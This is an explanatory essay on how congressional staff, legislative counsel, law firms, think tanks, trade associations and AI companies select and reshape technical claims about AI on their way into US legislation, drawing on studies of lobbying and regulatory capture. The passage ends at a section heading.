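# How congressional staff, law firms, think tanks and trade associations filter technical AI knowledge for lawmakers

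## How a technical claim about AI reaches a bill

Lawmakers in Congress and the US state legislatures now write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but few of them read AI research. Most learn what a model can do, how often it fails and what a safeguard costs from intermediaries, the people and organisations that pass technical knowledge from those who produce it to lawmakers. These include congressional staff, lobbyists, law firms, think tanks, trade associations (which companies in an industry jointly fund to represent them), technologists placed in congressional offices by fellowship programmes, and witnesses at hearings.

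Congressional staff, law firms, think tanks and trade associations all filter technical knowledge on its way to lawmakers, meaning they select, omit, shorten and reword it. Filtering is necessary because the safety report on a new model can run to hundreds of pages and a member may have ten minutes between votes. People disagree about who should do the filtering and how it affects the law, but the route is easier to agree on. A claim starts as a research finding and passes through a summary, a briefing, a staffer's note and drafting instructions into the text of a bill, which then goes through a hearing and amendments. In practice, claims skip steps or go through the process twice.

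### From the finding to the staffer's desk

A technical claim about AI starts when a university group, a company laboratory or a government institute tests a model and publishes the result, usually with qualifiers about how certain it is, when it holds and what it leaves out. The researchers or their press office tend to shorten the claim first, in an abstract or a post. Outside groups then shorten it again for Washington.

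*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, gathered the views of more than 140 people on this stage, including former members, staffers, scientists and lobbyists. They described different roles for the intermediaries. Think tanks, academics and non-profit groups teach staff and try to influence them. Lobbyists and trade associations argue for a company or industry, and also train staff on the technology. Executive-branch officials supply deep subject knowledge, often before anyone drafts a bill. Fellows translate technical material and tell an office when an idea will not work. Committee staff assess incoming technical material, find more experts, and make decisions on legislation.

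Several staffers in that study also told the Belfer Center that the best outside information was short, timely and written for its audience. So some of the pressure to cut comes from the staffers themselves. An analyst who sends a forty-page paper with every caveat in place may have less influence than one who sends a single page, regardless of merit.

Congress also has its own filter, the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan body within the Library of Congress. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020) describes a staff of about 620. The Service fielded more than 71,000 research requests in fiscal year 2019. Its analysts write public reports and confidential memos, and brief congressional staff in person. According to a staffer whom Cross and Gluck interviewed, committee reports regularly copy passages from the Service's work, so an analyst's exact wording can enter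 a bill's official record.

Demand for advice on AI has outgrown these channels. In *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that Capitol Hill staff come to him with much the same request, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI", often with no further direction. Transformer reported that when an office doesn't know enough about AI to judge the answers, briefings from AI companies fill the gap. Hammond has a stake in this account, because his foundation trains Hill staff on AI policy. Still, a request as vague as the one he describes leaves many decisions to whoever gives the first briefing, including which problem the bill should address.

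### Staff and the people who write the text

Two kinds of staff receive the briefings. Personal-office staff work for one member and spend most of their time running the office day to day and dealing with constituents. Committee staff work on their committee's subjects, are closely involved in drafting, and may handle only a single area such as patent law. The legal scholar Shobe (2014), who interviewed congressional staff and professional drafters, also found high turnover among committee staff. Between 2009 and 2011, when control of the House changed hands, all but two House committees kept fewer than 60 percent of their staff.

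The staffer uses the briefing to write the member a note, often a page long, that explains the problem, what a bill would do, who supports it and who will object. If the member agrees, the staffer goes to legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who turn policy instructions into statutory text. The House and the Senate each have their own office of legislative counsel.

The fullest evidence on who writes statutory text is a survey by Gluck and Bressman (2013), reported in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they asked 137 congressional counsels the same 171 questions. The counsels came from twenty-six committees and the two drafting offices, and were split roughly equally between the chambers and between the parties. The survey confirmed that members of Congress do not draft the text themselves, and that senior policy staff mostly do not either.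 One interviewee said legislative counsel write 99 percent of statutory text, though that figure is an insider's estimate rather than a count.

Later interviews support this. Between 2017 and 2019, Cross and Gluck interviewed more than twenty people in Congress's nonpartisan offices and twenty partisan staffers. They found that policy staff typically send legislative counsel an outline, often as bullet points, and get statutory language back. Sometimes the two sides then revise it together.

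Accounts differ on who writes bills. In an earlier case study of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Nourse and Schacter concluded that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters all write laws, and one of their interviewees used legislative counsel mainly for formatting. The drafters and committee staff whom Shobe interviewed reported that lobbyists, especially big law firms, had become much more likely to bring a draft with them. Committee staff told him that they treat such a draft as a starting point. These accounts are consistent if one separates a bill's first wording from its final wording. The first wording can come from almost anywhere, including a model bill, which is a template that an outside group writes for lawmakers to introduce, but legislative counsel usually controls the final wording.

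Part II of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014), Bressman and Gluck's survey of congressional staff, describes a disconnect between the staffers who help members make policy and the professional drafters who choose the words. These drafters, known as legislative counsel, may never see the research behind a bill on AI, only a staffer's interpretation of a briefing.

According to Shobe, a bill's drafter usually calls a meeting before writing anything, and lobbyists often join, though only with a staffer present. The drafter asks whom the policy applies to, who will carry it out, and what happens if someone ignores it. Drafters push hardest on definitions. They warn of a Nebraska law that let parents leave a "child" at a hospital without being prosecuted. The legislature meant newborns but didn't write that into the law, and parents came from around the country to leave children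 of all ages, including teenagers. Leaving "model" or "agent" undefined in an AI bill could cause a similar problem.

Drafters may not have time for such questions. Burke (2025) told a House subcommittee in his *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that his office had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, an average of more than 750 documents for each of its 68 attorneys. Members introduced only 10,564 of the bills. Requests in the first sixty days of the next Congress rose by 72 percent. The office had grown to 73 attorneys by April 2025, but 56 percent of them had less than ten years of service. Burke said the workload was leaving less time for the sessions in which drafters and staff work on a text together.

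His office had also opened a "formatting only" track, in which a staffer who already has proposed text can ask the office to put it into the proper form without legal review. This is a sensible way to save lawyers' time, and many of those bills are introduced only to make a point. But it also means that text from outside Congress can be introduced without the meeting where a nonpartisan lawyer would have asked what its terms mean.

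Statutory wording has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Congress could once leave a vague technical term for an agency's engineers to fill in, but it now has more reason to settle the detail itself. BPC Action, the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, cited the ruling, along with drafting requests that had "skyrocketed", when it asked Congress to support the House office in its 2027 budget. Agencies still help with drafting. *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations* (2017), by a former chief counsel of the Senate's labour subcommittee, discusses the confidential technical assistance that agency lawyers give to congressional drafters.

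### Discussion draft, hearing, amendment

Sponsors of a large bill often release its text for comment as a discussion draft before they formally introduce it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did so on June 4, 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a framework of nearly 270 pages for the most capable AI models. In a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Trahan asked workers, researchers and members of the public for input.

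A draft of that length goes through a second round of filtering when others summarize the bill. One day later, the law firm DLA Piper published *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a "10 minute read" whose subtitle picks out transparency, audits and preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws on the same matter. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed other contents, including cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research, international cooperation and catastrophic risk. A law firm writes for clients who will have to comply, so its emphasis on audits over education is unsurprising. Both lists are fair, but a staffer who read only the firm's headline would have a different idea of the bill from one who read only the newspaper's.

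Lawmakers can judge a draft even before it has been summarised. A group of House Democrats rejected this one on the day it was released. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in its statement that many of the civil society, industry, labour and academic organisations it works with shared its view. A member who asked that week what "the experts" thought of the draft could have received different answers depending on whose list of experts was used.

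If the sponsors introduce the bill, the committee in charge may hold a hearing. Committee staff largely choose and prepare the witnesses, and lobbyists suggest names. Shobe lists such suggestions, along with technical reports, among the services lobbyists ordinarily offer. The committee then meets for a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. Legislative counsel attend and write new language during the debate.

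Technical claims can lose their qualifiers when a bill moves quickly, because nobody reads hundreds of added pages to check the accuracy of a technical phrase. Burke gave the example of the 2025 defence authorisation bill, which left committee at 1,008 pages. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the text that passed ran to 1,484 pages.

Cost estimates can also change a bill's wording. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what each significant bill would cost, and 15 percent of the counsels in the survey mentioned the office's influence unprompted. One respondent told Bressman and Gluck that he avoids catch-all terms at the end of a list because they raise the estimate. In an AI bill, that habit would favour a closed list of named systems over a broad description, for budgetary rather than technical reasons.

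### The shorter route in the states

Every state has some kind of central drafting office, and California's is unusually large. Micheli (2020) put its staff at roughly 80 lawyers and their yearly output at 5,000 to 6,000 bills, plus more than 10,000 amendments. That is around 200 documents per attorney, about half the yearly load in the U.S. House's drafting office, although the two offices may not count in the same way. California members can introduce a measure only in "Legislative Counsel form", as Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel* explains, so outside text has to pass through the office.

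Most state legislatures have less time and fewer staff. The Texas legislature holds its regular session for 140 days every other year. In many smaller states, lawmakers keep other jobs and have no personal staff, and a handful of committee analysts cover every subject. A lobbyist or advocate there may brief the sponsor and hand over the bill text in the same meeting, so fewer people have a chance to distort a technical claim or ask where it came from.

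### Five ways a claim changes

A technical claim can change in five ways on its way to a bill, and these often occur together. The examples are invented, but real laws use the kind of definition in the last one.

- Selection is the choice of some findings over others. Of six studies on whether AI coding tools speed up programmers, a briefing cites the two with the largest gains.
- Omission drops a fact that belongs beside the claim. A memo reports that a chatbot answered questions about dangerous pathogens correctly and leaves out that an ordinary web search did as well.
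- A lost qualifier leaves the claim standing without its conditions. "The model completed the attack in a simulated network with no defenders" becomes "the model can carry out cyberattacks".
- Reframing keeps the finding and changes the kind of problem it stands for. The same error rate in medical chatbots appears in one memo as a danger to patients and in another as a liability risk for start-ups.
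- Conversion into a legal definition replaces a matter of degree with a line. "Highly capable model" becomes any model whose developer used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it, a test that policy people call a compute threshold.

An invented example shows how the effects of filtering add up. A university team tests an AI system, Model K, on 200 known software flaws, giving it the source code, a hint about where to look and ten attempts at each flaw. Model K produces a working attack on 62 of them, or 31 percent. Without the hints, it succeeds on 11. The team suspects that some of the flaws were in Model K's training data, because it succeeds on only 4 of the 40 newest, even with hints. The claim then passes through four intermediaries.

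| Hand (all invented) | The claim as it leaves that hand | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| University team | With source code, hints and ten attempts, Model K exploited 62 of 200 known flaws; without hints, 11; on the 40 newest, 4 | Complete |
| Think-tank analyst | "With expert hints, a leading AI model can exploit 31 percent of software vulnerabilities" | Selection of this paper from several; omission of the two weaker results |
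| Committee staffer | "AI can now hack a third of software, and China will have this soon" | Loss of the hints as a qualifier; reframing as a matter of national security |
| Legislative counsel | "Covered model" means a model able to exploit at least 30 percent of software vulnerabilities in testing | Conversion into a legal definition |

The resulting definition is close to useless, though no one in this chain has lied and each step is what a competent person might do under time pressure. Model K falls under the law if the tester supplies hints and far outside it otherwise. Even with hints, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so repeating the test could put the model on the other side of the threshold. A drafter with an hour to spare would ask which test, who runs it and under what conditions, and the staffer could answer only by going back to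 the paper.

### Why confidence can grow as knowledge thins

*Organizations* (1958), March and Simon's study of how firms and agencies make decisions, explains why the staffer might not go back. It describes "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes it on without the evidence or the doubts. The recipient can decide whether to trust the sender but has little means of checking the conclusion. March and Simon argued that whoever leaves out the doubts gains influence over every decision that rests on the conclusion. In the invented case, the think-tank analyst gains this influence without holding office or having a vote.

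The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" is a dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the making of technical knowledge. He set out the idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, and returned to it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems had plenty of doubts because they knew what the tests left out. People far from the programme, or loyal to a rival such as the manned bomber, also had strong doubts. Uncertainty was lowest among those who were committed to the missiles and used the figures without producing them.

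If MacKenzie's pattern holds for legislation, the most confident statements about AI will come from people one step away from the research, such as briefers, advocates and staffers who have just had a good briefing. This is only a prediction. MacKenzie based his schematic pattern on a few studies of other technologies, and AI fits it less well in one respect. The people who build the leading models often work for the companies that sell them, so their public confidence may not match their private doubts. Still, the pattern gives lawmakers and staff a reason to ask, at a hearing or when reading a memo, whether the person making a claim ran the experiment and, if not, what the people who did were unsure of.

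Uncertainty absorption does not necessarily lead to a bad outcome. A legislature that insisted on all the evidence would pass nothing, and a careful intermediary's conclusion may serve it better than raw data would. Much depends on who the intermediaries are, who pays them, and whether anyone in the legislature can check their work. There are four main views on these questions. The most favourable is that outside groups help by lending lawmakers expertise that legislatures do not pay for themselves. Critics of the industry argue that AI companies control the information, and through it the rules. A third view is that funders and political parties select the experts, so much of the filtering happens before any expert speaks. Many who study Congress as an institution blame the legislatures, which they consider too weak in staff, money and technical skill to test what anyone tells them.

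## The view that outside groups lend lawmakers expertise they lack

People who think well of this filtering argue that members of Congress have to pass laws on subjects such as pandemics and computer chips without training in them, so they rely on people who have it. The opening chapter of *Hearings on the Hill*, a study by Ban, Park and You of the witnesses who testify to congressional committees, is titled "Members of Congress Are Politicians, Not Experts". Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the publication Transformer that Congress is a legislature of amateurs, which he did not mean as an insult. Voters are supposed to elect people from different backgrounds, and in the American system those people write the laws with less help from civil servants than a parliament would get.

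AI widens the gap in expertise because much of the newest work happens inside companies. In ABC News' 2024 story *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Asu Ozdaglar, head of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, said that academics were keeping up but lacked industry's computing resources. In the same story, lobbyists for two groups that want different things from Congress both described their work as teaching. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called it "the primary thing that we do" and said that members of Congress want to be educated. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, said that briefings build trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote on any bill.

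Some lawmakers share this view. At the end of a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee on technology, told the witnesses that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Altman runs OpenAI. People who hold this view think the exchange went as it should, because practitioners explained the technology and an elected senator decided what to do about it.

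### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) gives a formal version of the argument to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists were buying votes or persuading members with information, they should concentrate on undecided members instead. Vote-buying should also cost more than lobbyists pay. The median contribution from a political action committee, through which a group gives to campaigns, was well under $1,000. Nor does vote-buying explain why members welcome think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to give.

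Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as a legislative subsidy, meaning free information and labour for a lawmaker who already shares the lobbyist's aim. They assume that legislators have to work to influence policy, have too little time and staff, and care about several issues, some more than others, while lobbyists specialise in a few. A legislator's office therefore divides its effort among its goals as a household divides its income, and the lobbyist's help works like extra income or a lower price. That help can be a policy analysis, a speech, an amendment, or political intelligence such as a count of who will vote which way.

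The appendix to their article defines a legislator's satisfaction as U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where A is progress on the lobbyist's issue, O is progress on everything else, and w is the weight she gives to A. The term ρ determines how readily she would trade progress on one for progress on the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A higher σ means she trades more readily.

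A hypothetical congressional office has 100 staff hours a month. The member gives equal weight to an AI bill and the rest of her agenda (w = 1) and is fairly willing to trade progress on one for progress on the other (σ = 2). Each hour of work yields one unit of progress on either. A lobbyist who wants the same bill can help in two ways.

| Offer (invented numbers) | Office hours on the AI bill | Lobbyist hours on the AI bill | Total on the AI bill | Office hours on everything else |
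|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Simple grant: 30 hours, no conditions | 35 | 30 | 65 | 65 |
| Matching grant: one hour for every two the office spends | 60 | 30 | 90 | 40 |

Under the simple grant, the lobbyist writes a speech and a briefing that the staffer would have written anyway. The staffer moves some of the saved time to other work, so 30 hours of help adds only 15 to the AI bill. Under the matching grant, the lobbyist helps only as the office puts in its own effort. An hour of the staffer's time on the AI bill then achieves more than an hour on anything else, so the staffer moves ten hours to it from other work. Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is more realistic, because an idea for an amendment is no use until someone in the office works out the details and finds colleagues to back it.

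The member's preferences are the same in all three rows because w never changes, but the result also depends on σ. If she trades time less easily between the AI bill and other work, with σ at one half, the same matching offer raises the total on the AI bill to about 67 hours and other work to 55. Lobbying on one issue can then free up time for the rest of her agenda.

The formulas also imply that lobbyists should help their strongest allies most. With the simple grant of 30 hours, a member who would give the AI bill only 30 of her 100 hours works nine extra hours on it, while the keener member works 15. Lobbyists should also prefer offices that get more done per hour, such as those of committee chairs. Hall and Deardorff add that offices should seek out like-minded lobbyists, much as Hill staff go to Samuel Hammond at the Foundation for American Innovation.

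They also argue that a lobbyist has no reason to mislead an ally, since both want the same result and a reputation for lying ends careers. They admit that this argument is weaker when the two sides share a goal but differ on the means, as often happens in AI policy. For example, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, may agree with a senator that America should lead in AI but disagree about whether selling chips abroad helps. Hammond made a similar point to Transformer, saying that the company has real experts on chips but that its revenue depends on the rules they would be explaining.

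Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a member's mind when the member's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, but they think these three conditions seldom occur together.

### Whether lobbying rewards sound analysis

The subsidy model explains why lobbyists supply information, but a lobbyist could supply bad information to a willing ally. Esterling (2004) argues in *The Political Economy of Expertise* that interest groups nonetheless push Congress to assess research, adopt policies that are likely to work and avoid those with too high a risk of failure. According to a short UMass profile, *Kevin M. Esterling*, his work shows that research can mobilise a reform's supporters and demobilise its opponents. Strong findings in favour of a reform give supporters a reason to lobby harder and opponents a reason to save their money, which helps policies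 that are better supported by research.

Esterling (2007) later applied the same view to campaign money in *Buying Expertise*. He used hearings on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to estimate how well each committee member could analyse policy. The more capable members attracted more contributions and spent more of their hearing time on analysis and less on symbolic points that appeal to constituents. He concluded that, over the long run, contributions give members an incentive to become better at policy. The study shows an association in one policy area, and capable members may attract money for other reasons, such as a good chance of becoming chair.

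The argument depends on research strong enough to discourage an opponent. Among Esterling's cases, federal experiments supported emissions trading, while the research on school choice and managed health care was ambiguous. AI policy looks more like the ambiguous cases, since few AI laws have been in force long enough to measure their effects. A company that wants no law at all also has little to lose if a weak one fails.

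Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found a group of expert lobbyists whom even politicians of the opposite party listen to, which supports the favourable view. But they also found that lobbyists switch subjects to follow politicians they know to new committees, and that lobbyists are paid a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise.

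### What the groups supply on AI

Law firms mostly supply summaries. Steptoe's *State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) sorts state bills by whether they affect consumers, developers or workplaces. For most bills, it gives the title, the status, a link and a sentence or two on the main provisions. A legislative aide can use a tracker to find a bill worth copying. Firms also send clients alerts on single bills, such as DLA Piper's ten-minute guide to the Great American AI Act.

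Trade associations also judge the bills they describe. *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sorts state AI bills into six types and follows each description with a paragraph headed "Impact". The association writes that safety rules for advanced models could stifle innovation and that chatbot rules could have unintended consequences for speech. Bills that set up a study group or task force are the only type it welcomes without reservation.

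Both documents discuss California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill on chatbots and children. Steptoe summarises it as barring companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot is not foreseeably capable of certain harmful things. CCIA writes that it "would effectively ban any chatbot that could potentially be accessed by children". This is a forecast, presumably based on how hard it would be for a developer to show that a chatbot could never do harm. The concern had support outside the industry, since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for being too broad. But CCIA omits the bill's condition, so a staffer who read only its version would not know that the bill had one.

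CCIA handles technical claims similarly. It objects to bills on watermarking, which embeds a mark identifying AI-generated content, partly because "watermarks can be easily removed". The difficulty of removing one depends on the method and on how much damage to the image the remover will accept, but CCIA cites no source and states no conditions. A busy office may still find the sentence more useful than a technical survey because it fits into a hearing question.

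Trade associations also supply labour. When a New Hampshire chatbot bill included a private right of action, which lets individuals sue, CCIA opposed the clause and worked with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors to remove it. This fits the subsidy model poorly, because the sponsors had included the clause in their original draft and CCIA wanted it removed.

Think tanks tend to supply longer analysis and training. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, identifies the main trends in state bills on private-sector AI that advanced or became law that year, and CCIA refers readers to it. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for conservative staff in Congress and the administration, and holds dinners and expert sessions for more senior policymakers. There is some evidence that think tanks bring more substance than most groups. Ban and colleagues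 measured how much of each witness's testimony at hearings from 1961 to 2018 consisted of policy statements that could in principle be proved wrong. Officials and witnesses from think tanks and research institutions scored highest. The hearings predate the current wave of AI bills, though, and the measure does not test whether the statements were accurate.

Companies supply knowledge of their own products, usually in slides, briefing papers and meetings. ABC News reported that their lobbyists spend much of their time explaining how AI works. It also reported that most AI lobbyists mainly want to convince Washington that fears of AI are overblown and that it should not copy the European Union's AI law. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia with a particular interest in AI, called opposition to the European approach the constant theme. Even technically accurate briefings can serve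 these lobbying goals.

### Who can afford to help

Critics of this view can accept most of its account of how lobbying works. Their main objection is that subsidies come from groups that can pay for them, so they can change what Congress works on without changing anyone's mind. In the matching-grant example, ten hours of staff time moved from other work to the lobbyist's bill. Suppose the office had been spending 50 hours on that other work, including 20 on a bill on AI in hiring that no lobbyist was helping with. If the cut falls evenly, the hiring bill now gets 16 hours. The member still cares about it as much as before and may never notice the cut.

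Hall and Deardorff raise this problem themselves: "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." The member took no bribe and did nothing an ethics committee could object to, but she gave more of her time to people with well-funded lobbyists than to people without. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on a similar argument by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In Lessig's account, legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and drift towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support.

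Public-interest groups can lend expertise too. Hall and Deardorff cite research suggesting that these groups have an advantage in policy analysis because of their reputation for accuracy. Groups like Krovi's do get meetings on AI. But Hall and Deardorff deny that this corrects the imbalance, because business interests have far more lobbyists. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told ABC News that academics trying to be heard over the industry were like someone explaining a point in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

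In the subsidy model, outside groups can also help legislators delay or stop policies they dislike. In 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists pointed to the lack of movement on AI regulation as evidence that the industry's campaign had worked. Many members had their own reasons to hold back, so the inaction alone does not show that the briefings caused it. Under the model, though, members who already wanted to wait would have received the most help.

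### What the view predicts

If Hall and Deardorff are right, most help on AI should go to members who already agree with the group providing it, especially those who run committees. These members should then produce more bills, amendments and speeches, but their stated positions should not change. Groups without campaign money should still get access to lawmakers. Research on other subjects only partly supports the first prediction, because lobbyists target wavering legislators as well as allies.

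In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether policy information from lobbyists changes legislators' positions. They worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and randomly chose which legislators would receive information on which pending bills. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who lobbied as a volunteer briefed members in person on veterans' bills, and a legislative staffer gave other members the same information. Members cosponsored a bill in 16.3 percent of cases with no briefing, 13.5 percent after a briefing from the veteran and 26.7 percent after one from the staffer. Part of the staffer's lead came from the bills he happened to be assigned. After adjustment, the lead fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so chance could explain it. In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and a trade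 association president emailed members about education funding. Hardly any members tweeted their support, whether or not they had received the information.

Those results fit the model's prediction that lobbyists' information doesn't change lawmakers' positions, but they don't test the rest of the model. The lobbyists approached randomly chosen members, whereas Hall and Deardorff expect them to pick allies, and the experiments measured members' public support for bills rather than the work they did on them. The bills were also largely finished, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may matter more earlier, when someone is drafting or amending the text.

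The subsidy view assumes that legislators know what they want, and this is the assumption that fits AI least well. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to spend little time on uncommitted members, because the help might be wasted. Yet many offices came to AI with no settled position, and the industry's campaign of general education seems well suited to them. An office that is still forming a view may get its goals as well as its facts from a briefing. If later evidence shows that companies concentrated on such offices, or that members' positions moved after the briefings, it would be wrong to call the briefings a subsidy.

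## The view that companies control the information lawmakers get

Critics of the AI industry think companies already shape lawmakers' goals as well as the facts they receive. The firms that build the leading models know the most about how those models work, decide how much of that knowledge to release, and fund many of the people who interpret it. If the critics are right, a lawmaker who consults several experts may still be choosing among options the industry has already narrowed.

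The result is usually called regulatory capture, which means that rules are steered away from the public interest towards the interests of those regulated. People who fear it disagree about what it looks like in AI. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* identifies it with weak oversight, and argues that the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 research agreements with AI companies showed a government following industry's expertise. Much of the industry then fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review for a narrow class of advanced models.

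The law professor Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape any statute aimed at their products, so he wants legislatures to rely on general law such as contract and tort. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator. Ball is more concerned about pressure from the many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, than about technology companies, which he says have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out.

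### What would prove capture

Coglianese's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* suggests that all sides see capture because people disagree about what good policy is and there are always plenty of rules to dislike.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone claiming capture has to do three things:

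- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry worked for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few claims meet that standard. Scholars have long cited an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general. He advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss note that this was a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter. It doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

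In his chapter of the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter warns against inferring capture from a match between a rule and a company's wishes. The company's interest and the public's may coincide, or officials may have had good reasons to take something about the firm into account. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, similarly argued that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one.

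A trade association opposed the clause in New Hampshire's chatbot bill that let individuals sue, and worked with the sponsors to remove it. This is evidence that the association meant to change the bill and acted to do so. A claim of capture would still need an argument that the clause served the public, which people who think such lawsuits mostly enrich lawyers would reject.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Dickinson's case for restraint is much stronger if capture of AI law would be strong. If it would be weak, a legislature could reasonably pass the law and try to limit industry's influence.

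### Control through too much information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defined information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over an agency's rules. It works without bribes, promises of jobs or sympathetic officials. She was writing about the ordinary US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and then issues a final version.

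The law requires the agency to consider everything it receives, and nothing limits how much a participant may send, while appeal courts restrict the length of a brief and even its font size. Material in the agency's record can also support a later lawsuit, so a well-funded company has good reason to submit every study and objection it can find. Each filing makes the rulemaking more work for everyone else to follow. Public interest groups find it harder to keep up and to explain to donors why an obscure technical dispute matters, so some drop out. The agency then faces a record and a threat of lawsuits that come mostly from one side.

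Wagner called the root cause "filter failure", because the system doesn't make participants sort and shorten their material before they submit it. She also thought information capture could be unintentional, so some of it falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. For example, if honest engineers swamp an agency with detail, the rule may turn out the way their industry wanted even though they didn't mean it to.

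This problem takes a different form in Congress. No law requires members to consider every submission, and staffers told the Belfer Center that they valued short documents. If a company sent a committee ten thousand pages, probably nobody would read them. Controlling which few facts reach lawmakers ought to work better than flooding them with information.

### What seventeen interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which methods AI companies were using to influence US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible methods and asked what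 others there were and which mattered most in AI policy.

| Method | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that depend on industry for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding what went into a model's training data |
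| Status | 7 | Presenting people who build AI as the only ones who understand it |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting media events |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commenting on a federal AI risk framework |

These counts record what experts had noticed, and the table they saw probably prompted some of their answers. The sample is also small and not random. But the ranking is informative, because the interviewees could have chosen overload, the method closest to Wagner's, and almost none did. Far more described companies giving out too little information or choosing what officials would talk about.

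Companies can set the agenda through accurate technical discussion. The former congressional staffer said they like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more. Once a discussion is about how to measure a model's errors, groups without engineers find it hard to take part, and the question of whether anyone should use the model for a given purpose may never come up. The staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government experts on cybercrime. Their evidence mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company, and a member without a second source would have had trouble telling the two apart.

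Trade associations can add to companies' influence. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that governments defer to what looks like industry consensus. Two European experts thought the largest companies might have more say than other members over the associations' positions. A lawmaker who hears the same view from an association and its biggest member could easily mistake it for two independent opinions.

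The experts mainly feared that AI rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI already reflected capture, and Wei and colleagues cautioned against concluding that it did.

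A larger count appeared in 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers at four universities searched news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. They counted 249 instances, and influence over how people discuss and understand AI was among the most common types. However, news articles record attempts at influence better than results, so the count may include failed attempts, which aren't capture.

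### Safety research as a reason to wait

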